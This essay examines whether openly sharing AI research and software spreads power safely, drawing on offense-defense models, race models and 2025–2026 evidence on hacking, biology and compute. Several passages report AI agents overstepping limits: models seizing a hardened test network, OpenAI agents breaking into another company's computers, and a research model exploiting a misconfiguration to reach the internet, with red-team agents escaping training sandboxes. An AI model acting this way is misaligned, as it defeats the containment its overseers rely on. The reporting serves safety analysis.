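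The assumption that attacks are independent may be too pessimistic. If 500 people all lack the same skill or ingredient, they will tend to fail together. But an attacker who escapes punishment can try again, so one persistent person might count as dozens of attackers.

Bostrom gave an example of this kind of danger in his paper on openness. He supposed that maturing biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, while protecting against its release remains prohibitively expensive. If many independent actors had the technology, he expected one of them to release the microbe eventually, whether by accident, in a war, as blackmail or out of a wish to destroy the world. The other actors' good intentions wouldn't help much, because they couldn't afford to stop it from spreading.

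Bostrom didn't claim biotechnology would turn out this way, but he thought the same problem might arise in cyberwarfare, drone weapons or something superintelligent AIs had yet to invent. A single such technology could be enough. This danger was one of his reasons for favoring a singleton, and he later developed the idea into the vulnerable world hypothesis.

Having a better AI than the attacker might not be enough either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts protein structures. Even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

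### More AI on both sides

If everyone gets AI, both attackers and defenders become more capable, and it isn't obvious who gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied what happens when both sides increase their investment together. They argued that in many conflicts, this growth helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their clearest example is a search for flaws in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that an attacker and a defender each look for them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds *x* flaws, the attacker can expect to have *x*(1 − *x*/100) usable ones:

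| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search only a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort helps the attacker. But when both search thoroughly, the defender finds nearly everything the attacker does. Similarly, a small army defending a border has to leave gaps that an invader can break through, but a large enough army can defend the whole line.

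This pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every weak point, which isn't always possible. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting. On average, one missile gets through out of 10, and 100 get through out of 1,000. The ship can't close every gap by firing more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected growth to keep helping the attacker in this case. They thought swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover and coordinate, but were far from certain.

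They left attacks with pathogens for later work. Defending against every disease someone might design seems hard, since most vaccines protect against only one or a few. Clean indoor air and good masks might come closer, since they would work against many airborne diseases at once.

The software example also favors defenders more than real life does. It assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers write new code all the time. It treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but someone still has to write a fix and persuade people to install it.

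If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would leave attackers with fewer that only they know about. This would help the founders' case. Bostrom worried that AIs built from the same code might all fail together, but in a search for software flaws, everyone having the same tools would be an advantage, as long as defenders used them as diligently as attackers did.

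### When does publishing help defenders?

OpenAI planned to share research as well as finished AI, and research can help attackers and defenders unequally. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined this after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Researchers who wanted to publish similar models replied with arguments from computer security, where people who find flaws usually publish them after giving the software's maker a chance to fix them.

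Shevlane and Dafoe thought computer security was an unusually favorable case. Publishing does little for attackers who would have learned the same thing anyway or who can't use it. It does a lot for defenders if it tells them something new, if a good defense exists and if they can spread that defense cheaply. These conditions vary a great deal between fields:

| What researchers publish | Is there a good defense? | How easily does it spread? |
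|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Usually, often within weeks | Easily, through automatic updates |
| A way to copy a building's master key | Only a different system of locks | Slowly, one building at a time |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes; there is still no HIV vaccine | Slowly, even when a vaccine exists |
| How to enrich uranium for a bomb | Almost none | There is little to spread |

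Nuclear research also shows that knowledge useful for attack may be nearly useless for defense. Publishing a uranium centrifuge design in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either country build better bomb shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws, because it often exploits the ways people ordinarily deal with one another. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone and obtain money. The fraud worked because people rely on voices to recognize each other, which a software update can't change.

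Defenders might use AI to detect what other AI produces, but this has limits too. The researchers who built Grover, a program that writes fake news, also built a detector for its articles. When they used the detector to remove the articles it recognized, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained it on many new examples. An attacker who has the detector can filter their own articles the same way.

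Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security and accepted that the benefits to science and the economy might still justify publication. They also wrote before AI became good at finding software flaws, which defenders can often fix.

The kind of work a laboratory publishes affects which attackers benefit. A new scientific idea is most useful to skilled groups that couldn't quite have found it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and a trained model's weights help those who can't afford to train their own. OpenAI's original promise to encourage the publication of papers and code would therefore have helped fairly capable people most, while giving everyone a finished AI would also help those with little skill or money.

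Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Altman had used a similar excuse in May 2015, when he proposed building AI because it was going to happen anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. But a rule for the whole field protects people only if nearly everyone follows it, and a laboratory can't assume that its rivals will.

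### What happened with hacking

By late 2026 the evidence on AI and hacking was worrying, but it covered attackers more than defenders. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported on an attack against a simulated company network that had strong protections and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's most protected part in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost less than $500, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

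The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The network was also smaller and simpler than most real ones, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. The test shows that an AI can beat good automatic protections when it has time to work, but not what would happen if the defenders had an equally capable AI, which was the situation the founders had in mind.

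Peter Haigh, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also warned that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization. But he said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and he advised organizations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

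Many organizations take far longer to install fixes. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, a malicious program called WannaCry spread around the world through the many computers that still lacked the fix, disrupting British hospitals and many other victims. AI can shorten the time needed to find a flaw and write a fix, but a hospital still has to install it without breaking equipment that patients depend on.

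Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, argued in September 2026 that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. One likely reason is that a company risks a costly failure if it lets an AI change its systems, while an attacker doesn't much care what he breaks. But Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have been keeping up, at least for those few months.

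The NCSC later reported a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which shut down services or broke into systems. According to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers exploited flaws that defenders already knew about. Many used cheap open models, which are less capable than the best ones. AI gave them an advantage by letting them work quickly and persistently at low cost.

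In these attacks, as in the toy case, many attempts eventually produce a success, but one break-in is rarely a catastrophe. A company with good backups can often recover, so society can survive many such failures. That would change if a single intrusion could shut down a country's electricity for months.

Old weaknesses also explain most ordinary break-ins. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations in the NCSC's annual review began in one of four familiar ways. Attackers exploited programs exposed to the internet, tricked people with fake messages, misused valid accounts or exploited remote access services. Better AI for everyone won't fix these problems unless organizations spend the time and money to use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) says the same of Garfinkel and Dafoe's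 result, which can favor defenders only if companies invest in defense.

AI developers have responded by giving some people access before others. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios reported that the company would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Trusted defenders who get a powerful tool a few months before attackers can use that time to find and fix flaws. This helps defense even if defenders don't stay stronger than attackers, but the head start lasts only until attackers get a similar model.

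The founders also wanted to protect people from misuse, but their method was nearly the opposite. A small company outside the chosen group has to hope that the developer has chosen well and that others will protect the software it uses.

### What happened in biology

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology found less effect than many experts had expected. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the best language models of mid-2025, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The companies' safety filters were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance on five tasks that together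 resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 with the internet but no AI (6.6 percent) completed all three central tasks. That difference could easily be due to chance. On one of the tasks, growing cells in a dish, 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeded, but chance could plausibly explain that difference too.

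The trial can't rule out that AI made a difference. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. Because so few did, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hurt slightly or helped a good deal. The AI group also had a higher success rate than the other group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

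These results fit Goertzel and Pitt's view that malicious people often can't turn published science into working technology. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn laboratory skills more easily by watching than by reading. If AI increased the number of capable attackers in the toy case by 40 percent, from 5 to 7, the chance that all of them fail would drop only from about 95 to 93 percent. Much larger increases would be dangerous, and the trial can't rule them out for later models.

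There are other reasons for caution about the result. Someone with a little training might know which questions to ask and gain more from AI than a beginner would. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable trial of newer ones. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately, while a real attacker would have to find equipment and make the whole process work.

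Hong and colleagues studied only the work of making a virus, not whether AI helps doctors detect an outbreak or researchers develop a vaccine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. That is only one study, but medical defenses move slowly, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

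Researchers designed one of the first Covid vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Britain and the United States didn't authorize any Covid vaccine until December, after about 1.5 million people had died by official counts, and most of the world waited longer. AI might make the design even faster, but testing, manufacturing and delivery took nearly all the time.

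Some biological defenses work before an outbreak begins. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders and refuse to make dangerous sequences, which might stop hundreds of would-be attackers at once. It can do this whether or not the public has powerful AI, but the checks protect people only if the company's competitors check their orders too.

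## Does sharing research make the race to build AI less safe?

Even if nobody misuses AI, sharing research could make AI more dangerous by pushing developers to hurry. This was the main worry in Bostrom's paper on openness, published as a technical report in 2016 and a journal article in 2017. He asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared somewhat more than they already did. He knew of no academic work that addressed the question directly, so he set out the considerations he could think of and roughly judged how much each one mattered. He concluded that openness was probably good in the short term, but he doubted that sharing code and scientific ideas would be good in the long term.

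Bostrom thanked DeepMind's three founders for their comments, and his paper's warning against openness suited DeepMind better than it suited OpenAI. But he also thanked Paul Christiano, who was working at OpenAI by 2017, and readers can check Bostrom's reasoning themselves.

### Why openness looks good at first

Bostrom asked whether openness would speed up AI in the near future and whether that would be good. Publishing existing code lets more people use it at almost no cost. The effect on new research is harder to predict, because companies invest in research partly because they hope to profit from ideas that others don't have. A law or custom that made every company share might therefore reduce research spending.

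If only one laboratory chooses to share its research, as OpenAI did, its rivals still have a reason to invest in their own, because they can profit from keeping it secret. Even then, free research might displace commercial research, as sometimes happens in an economic model that Bostrom cited. His best guess was that a charitable laboratory would speed up progress more by publishing than by keeping its work secret, especially if it worked on theory.

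He thought faster progress would probably do more good than harm at first. Self-driving vehicles, for example, might eventually prevent most of the estimated 1.2 million deaths a year from road accidents. He took the risks of military AI, surveillance and lost jobs seriously, but expected the benefits to outweigh them, largely because technology had made people better off in the past.

In the long term, the answer depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives, a delay of even one year would mean that tens of millions of people die before they could benefit. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might therefore accept some extra risk to get it sooner. They might also welcome a close race, because it makes the gains more likely to be widely shared, and even a small share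 could make a person very rich. Someone who cares equally about future generations should worry more about a catastrophe that would prevent them from existing.

Faster progress also leaves less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom expected safety researchers to share most of their work anyway, so extra openness would mainly help everyone else. But he thought a modest increase in openness would change the speed of progress only slightly, and he gave more weight to its effect on competition.

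### How a narrow lead makes caution expensive

AI developers differ in their algorithms, code, data and computing power. If they all share their algorithms and code, they will differ only in data and computing power. More developers will then be close behind the leader, and its lead will be smaller.

Bostrom asked what would happen if a developer finished a very capable AI and needed another six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. The developer might not be able to do this work earlier if the controls depend on details of the finished system. If its nearest rival is a year behind, it can do the work and still be six months ahead. If the rival is only two months behind, the rival will catch up four months before the work is done, and the careful developer may have no influence over what happens next.

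A safety method might also make an AI less useful. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a big lead could use the slower AI for a while as it looked for a better method or tried to persuade other countries and companies to keep unsafe AI switched off. In a close race, a developer that used the slower AI would probably lose.

At least one developer is more likely to go ahead without safeguards when there are more competitors, much as the risk of a nuclear catastrophe rises with the number of countries that have the bomb. A larger group would also find it harder to agree on limits. Alexander's Dr. Amoral was careless to begin with, but even a careful developer might skip safety work to keep up.

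All this assumes that a developer with a long lead would use it to work on safety. If the developer would only use the time to make its AI more powerful, shortening its lead does little harm. The founders didn't trust Google to use its lead well, so they had less reason than Bostrom to want to preserve it.

It also matters who shares. Suppose the leader knows ten useful ideas that its rival doesn't, and the rival knows four that the leader doesn't. If both publish everything, they are even. But if only the rival publishes, the leader's advantage grows from six ideas to ten. In 2018, Karpathy worried that OpenAI's publishing would help Google in this way. By Bostrom's reasoning, a larger lead would have given Google more time to be careful, but also more power.

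### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI's launch, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so taking precautions slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

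Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins if *e* is 0, while at 1 each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability, and whichever takes the fewest safety precautions is likely to win.

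Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The calculation is easiest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

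When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and five teams each choose 1/5. Each team is more reckless when there are more teams because it is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose recklessness causes a disaster, while the benefit of getting ahead stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues plotted the danger for two and five teams at two levels of enmity. When *μ* is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

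| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Nobody knows what *μ* or *e* would be in a real race, so the percentages aren't forecasts, and the direction of the effects is more interesting. Reducing enmity always lowers the danger, and adding teams usually raises it. But adding teams can lower the danger when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the danger falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

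In the model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), shrinking the lead from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.1. So a developer that announces how capable its AI is might make the race more dangerous even if the announcement doesn't help anyone build AI.

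In the model, openness would probably increase the number of teams. It might also make them more alike, which would lower *μ*. If *μ* fell from 1 to 0.5, the danger from two hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability would rise from 50 to 75 percent. But Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing technology and discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity. If openness turned two hostile teams into five that were half as hostile, and all the teams knew one another's capabilities, the danger would stay at about 67 percent. Whether openness makes the race safer in the model therefore depends on how much it reduces hostility and how many teams it adds, and nobody has measured either.

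The model leaves out a good deal. A reader in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that teams would need at least some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. If unsafe systems are unreliable, cutting corners may not help a team win. The reader also suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The teams in the model can't bargain with one another, although Armstrong and colleagues recommended that real teams try to merge or agree on limits.

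### What openness might do for safety

Bostrom thought openness could help with the control problem by letting outsiders work on it. Openness would also let them make an AI more powerful, so it isn't obvious that it would favor safety. He suggested two reasons it might. Developers get plenty of feedback about what their AI can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outsiders may be better at noticing when they do. Safety also benefits everybody, so people who don't stand to profit from the AI may be more willing than its developer to work on safety.

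The second reason favors secrecy for an exceptionally careful laboratory, because openness might attract outsiders who care less about safety than its staff do. But Bostrom pointed out that most laboratories will think they are exceptionally careful whether they are or not. OpenAI and DeepMind could each have used that belief as an excuse for secrecy.

The other large benefit he saw was that openness might give developers less reason to race. If they all expect to share in the gains whoever wins, losing matters less and they can be more careful. In the model, this means lower enmity. OpenAI's promise to benefit everyone could have had this effect if its rivals had believed it.

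But they would have had little reason to rely on it if OpenAI could change its mind. Bostrom noticed that a laboratory might avoid most of the long-term danger by publishing early and closing later, since early discoveries would probably spread anyway before anyone built a dangerous AI. Sutskever described a similar plan to Musk in January 2016. But a laboratory that keeps the option of closing can't use its openness as a credible promise to share the gains, or count on it to prevent a monopoly later.

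A developer can get some of these benefits without publishing its code. Bostrom thought it was clearly good to share safety techniques, as long as this didn't reveal too much else, and generally good to be open about a project's goals and who controls it. He also suggested that developers could own stock in one another or start joint projects, so that each would gain if another succeeded. OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a careful rival that was close to AGI served a similar purpose.

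### Did OpenAI itself make the race worse?

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 LessWrong post, applied this reasoning to OpenAI. Its author thought that DeepMind had once been far enough ahead to take its time and check its work if it was about to do something dangerous. By 2017 many people saw OpenAI as a close competitor, and it was helping to create others by publishing its results. The author argued that having a rival made DeepMind more dangerous than it had been on its own.

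The argument that sharing research makes the race less safe combines two complaints, one about OpenAI competing at all and one about it publishing its work. Even if OpenAI had published nothing, it would have given DeepMind a reason to hurry, because it hired excellent researchers and wanted to build general AI first. Publishing could make things worse by helping others catch up.

The argument is also weaker if OpenAI wasn't close behind Google. By early 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and a rival that far behind would put little pressure on the leader. OpenAI became a much stronger competitor later, when it was publishing a smaller share of its work, so competition and openness didn't rise together.

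The post's author thought it more likely that neither company's research would lead to superintelligence. In that case, there would be no dangerous race to speed up, and sharing the research would be a public service. The author still worried that OpenAI would draw money and attention away from groups working on long-term safety. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of such work, had just given OpenAI more than it had recently given four of those groups combined.

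The founders could have replied that DeepMind's lead would help little if Google would not use it for safety. Neither side could prove its case, because nobody had yet seen how a leading developer would behave when safety required it to stop.

### Who could afford to pause in 2026?

Anthropic, which makes Claude, had made what sounded like a promise to stop. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it got ahead of its own safety procedures.

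Anthropic replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

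Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, an AI that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic would then delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, but only for as long as it believed it had "a significant lead". In the second, every competitor with such an AI has strong safety measures. Anthropic would then delay until its own were at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which a rival is careless, the case that worried Bostrom most.

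The change was smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for it, says that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this was appropriate. It said in a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the policy didn't cover. But a company can also choose not to pause, and competition would make that choice more tempting.

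OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, it announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

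OpenAI used the time to strengthen its defenses. It had teams of AI agents try to break out, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving its training and testing into offline environments. It is harder to judge whether 11 days were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

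These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a short time without waiting for its rivals to stop too. That counts against the strongest version of Bostrom's argument, in which even a brief delay makes the leader lose its place. But six months is more than 16 times as long as 11 days, and OpenAI's decision is little evidence of whether it would have stopped for that long.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and another break-in could have driven away customers or led to lawsuits. This fits the LessWrong reader's objection that some kinds of safety help a developer compete. Developers in a race are more likely to drop precautions against dangers that seem remote or would mostly harm other people.

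The immediate pressure in 2026 came from competition, and openness was at most a background cause. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most capable models' weights and much of their research secret, and Anthropic gave what its competitors might do as its reason for changing its policy. The race also did not become less intense as the leading laboratories published less, as it should have if openness had been the main cause.

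Earlier openness probably helped create competition among AI laboratories, as when others built on Google's transformer. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs, which Bostrom considered another important route, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. More secrecy from the start might have given Google a longer lead, but it is hard to say how much longer, or whether Google would have used the extra time to be careful.

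Even if the leading companies now stopped publishing altogether, they would still watch one another. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. They have an interest in saying so, since it excuses them from stopping first, but their view is consistent with the model, in which a team that becomes more careful on its own is more likely to lose.

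## Does free software spread power when computers are scarce?

Developers who share all their algorithms and code will still differ in how many computers they have. The founders' argument works only if people have AIs of roughly equal capability. Free software can't provide that by itself if capability depends mostly on expensive machines.

In a hypothetical example, a rich laboratory has ten times as many computers as a poor one, but the poor one's programs need only a fifth as much computing power to get the same result, so the rich laboratory is only twice as capable. If both publish everything, the rich laboratory's advantage grows to ten times. If the rich laboratory had instead started with the better programs, publishing would have cut its advantage from fifty times to ten. Openness therefore narrows the gap when the richer side has the better ideas and widens it when the poorer side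 does, which is the position OpenAI hoped to be in.

### If hardware is the bottleneck

Bostrom thought that if everyone had the same algorithms, influence over the future would more closely match existing wealth and power. Computers can be bought, many countries have them, and governments can partly control who gets them. A breakthrough in algorithms depends more on luck and could come from one small team. He judged that a single company was more likely to make a breakthrough than to acquire most of the world's computing power. Anyone who would rather leave AI to existing governments, elites and ordinary people than to whichever laboratory happened to make the breakthrough therefore had a reason to favor openness.

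Existing powers would share control in proportion to their wealth and political power, which isn't quite what the founders wanted. A poor person would have very little control, and the arrangement would suit Google much better than OpenAI. It might stop an upstart laboratory from ruling the world, but it wouldn't give everyone an AI of comparable strength.

### If one idea is the bottleneck

Openness favors small groups instead if the world already has enough computers and lacks only ideas, as Bostrom's model of missing ideas illustrated. The model assumes that each researcher has key ideas at an average rate of *r* per year, so the chance that a lone researcher finds a particular idea within *y* years is

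*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

A group of *n* researchers has ideas *n* times as fast, so its chance is

*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*)

As before, the group's advantage is (*q*/*p*)^*k* when *k* independent ideas are missing. With *ry* at 0.1 and a group of ten, the model gives these results:

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
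| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | 293 times |

Openness lowers *k*. When only one idea is missing, the group's advantage is a little smaller than its size because two members will sometimes have the same idea.

There may also be many more lone researchers than groups. Suppose 100 people work separately and compete with one group of ten. If three ideas are missing, the chance that any of the 100 finds them all is about 8 percent, compared with 25 percent for the group. If one idea is missing, at least one of the 100 will almost certainly find it, and the chance that one does so before the group is 91 percent. The case for worrying about lone researchers therefore gets stronger as the published research becomes more complete.

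The model leaves out computing power, though. If discovering or testing an idea takes a large cluster of machines, the 100 people working alone may never find it. Bostrom didn't know in 2016 whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck, so he couldn't say whether openness would strengthen or weaken existing powers.

### What OpenAI learned in 2017

At first, OpenAI expected progress in AI to depend mainly on new ideas. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He thought that top people produced such ideas and that massive computing clusters were worth having but played "a less important role".

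Even so, OpenAI, which was meant to be a counterweight to one giant company, was arranging to use another's computers less than a year after its launch. It was looking for cheap computing power, and in September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth over three years for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the offer made him "feel nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement.

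Sutskever had changed his mind about clusters by 12 June 2017, according to an update in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He explained that a large cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once but didn't make a single large experiment much faster. A university could compete with Google because this was not a great advantage. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs, the main chips used to train AI, on one experiment. Sutskever now thought that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. The smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger, and OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within two months.

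A month later he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000, which he expected to cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 to $6 million to run for a year. Google Brain would still have had 20 times as many. This gap helps explain why he wanted exclusive access to Cerebras's chips, which he thought would put OpenAI far ahead. That plan depended on keeping the best hardware from everyone else.

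Sutskever still thought several key ideas were missing, but he expected researchers to find them if they had enough hardware, much as physicists would work out the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator. If he was right, ideas come faster to people with more computers, whereas in Bostrom's model they come to everyone at the same rate.

There are reasons to read these emails with some caution. Sutskever was asking for money, his figures for rivals were estimates, and he was far too optimistic about other things, such as robotics, which he predicted in July would be "completely solved" within three years. But his view of hardware matches what the company did next. OpenAI has said it realized in early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars a year.

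Publishing also helped a richer rival at least once. In a list of good news on 20 July 2017, Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to get its "parkour results", in which simulated figures learned to run and jump over obstacles. By January 2018, Karpathy saw this kind of copying as a danger, because he thought new algorithms were "inert" without enough computing power to exploit them. He noted that Google's parent company had earned about $20 billion in 2016, while DeepMind's operating expenses, excluding computers, were about $250 million.

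### Who has the computers?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned roughly 25 percent, the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

The companies that use the hardware aren't always the ones that own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

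| Laboratory | Computing power used, in H100s | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 17 times as much computing power as two years earlier, and used enough electricity for roughly 1.5 million American homes. It committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. In 2017, Sutskever thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI. The two spending figures aren't exactly comparable, because about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers.

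OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent most of what they use. A company can therefore become a leading AI developer without owning data centers, but it needs billions of dollars and a data center owner willing to rent to it.

Bostrom expected that no single company would get most of the world's computers, and so far none has. Epoch AI estimates that three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together probably had fewer than 4 million of the about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. If Google misused its quarter of the total, the owners of a third of the rest could match it, assuming computing power is a fair measure of strength. Four or five giant companies might therefore check one another, but the balance would be only among them. Even if everyone in the world had an equal share of the 16 million, about 500 people would have to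 share each H100-equivalent.

Governments have also used hardware to exert control, as Bostrom thought they might. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late 2026 the United States tightened its rules on renting computing power in Asia to Chinese companies. Zhipu AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases, even though data centers in the region had spare capacity. Chinese researchers could still be short of chips even if they could read everything their American rivals published.

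### Running a free model isn't free

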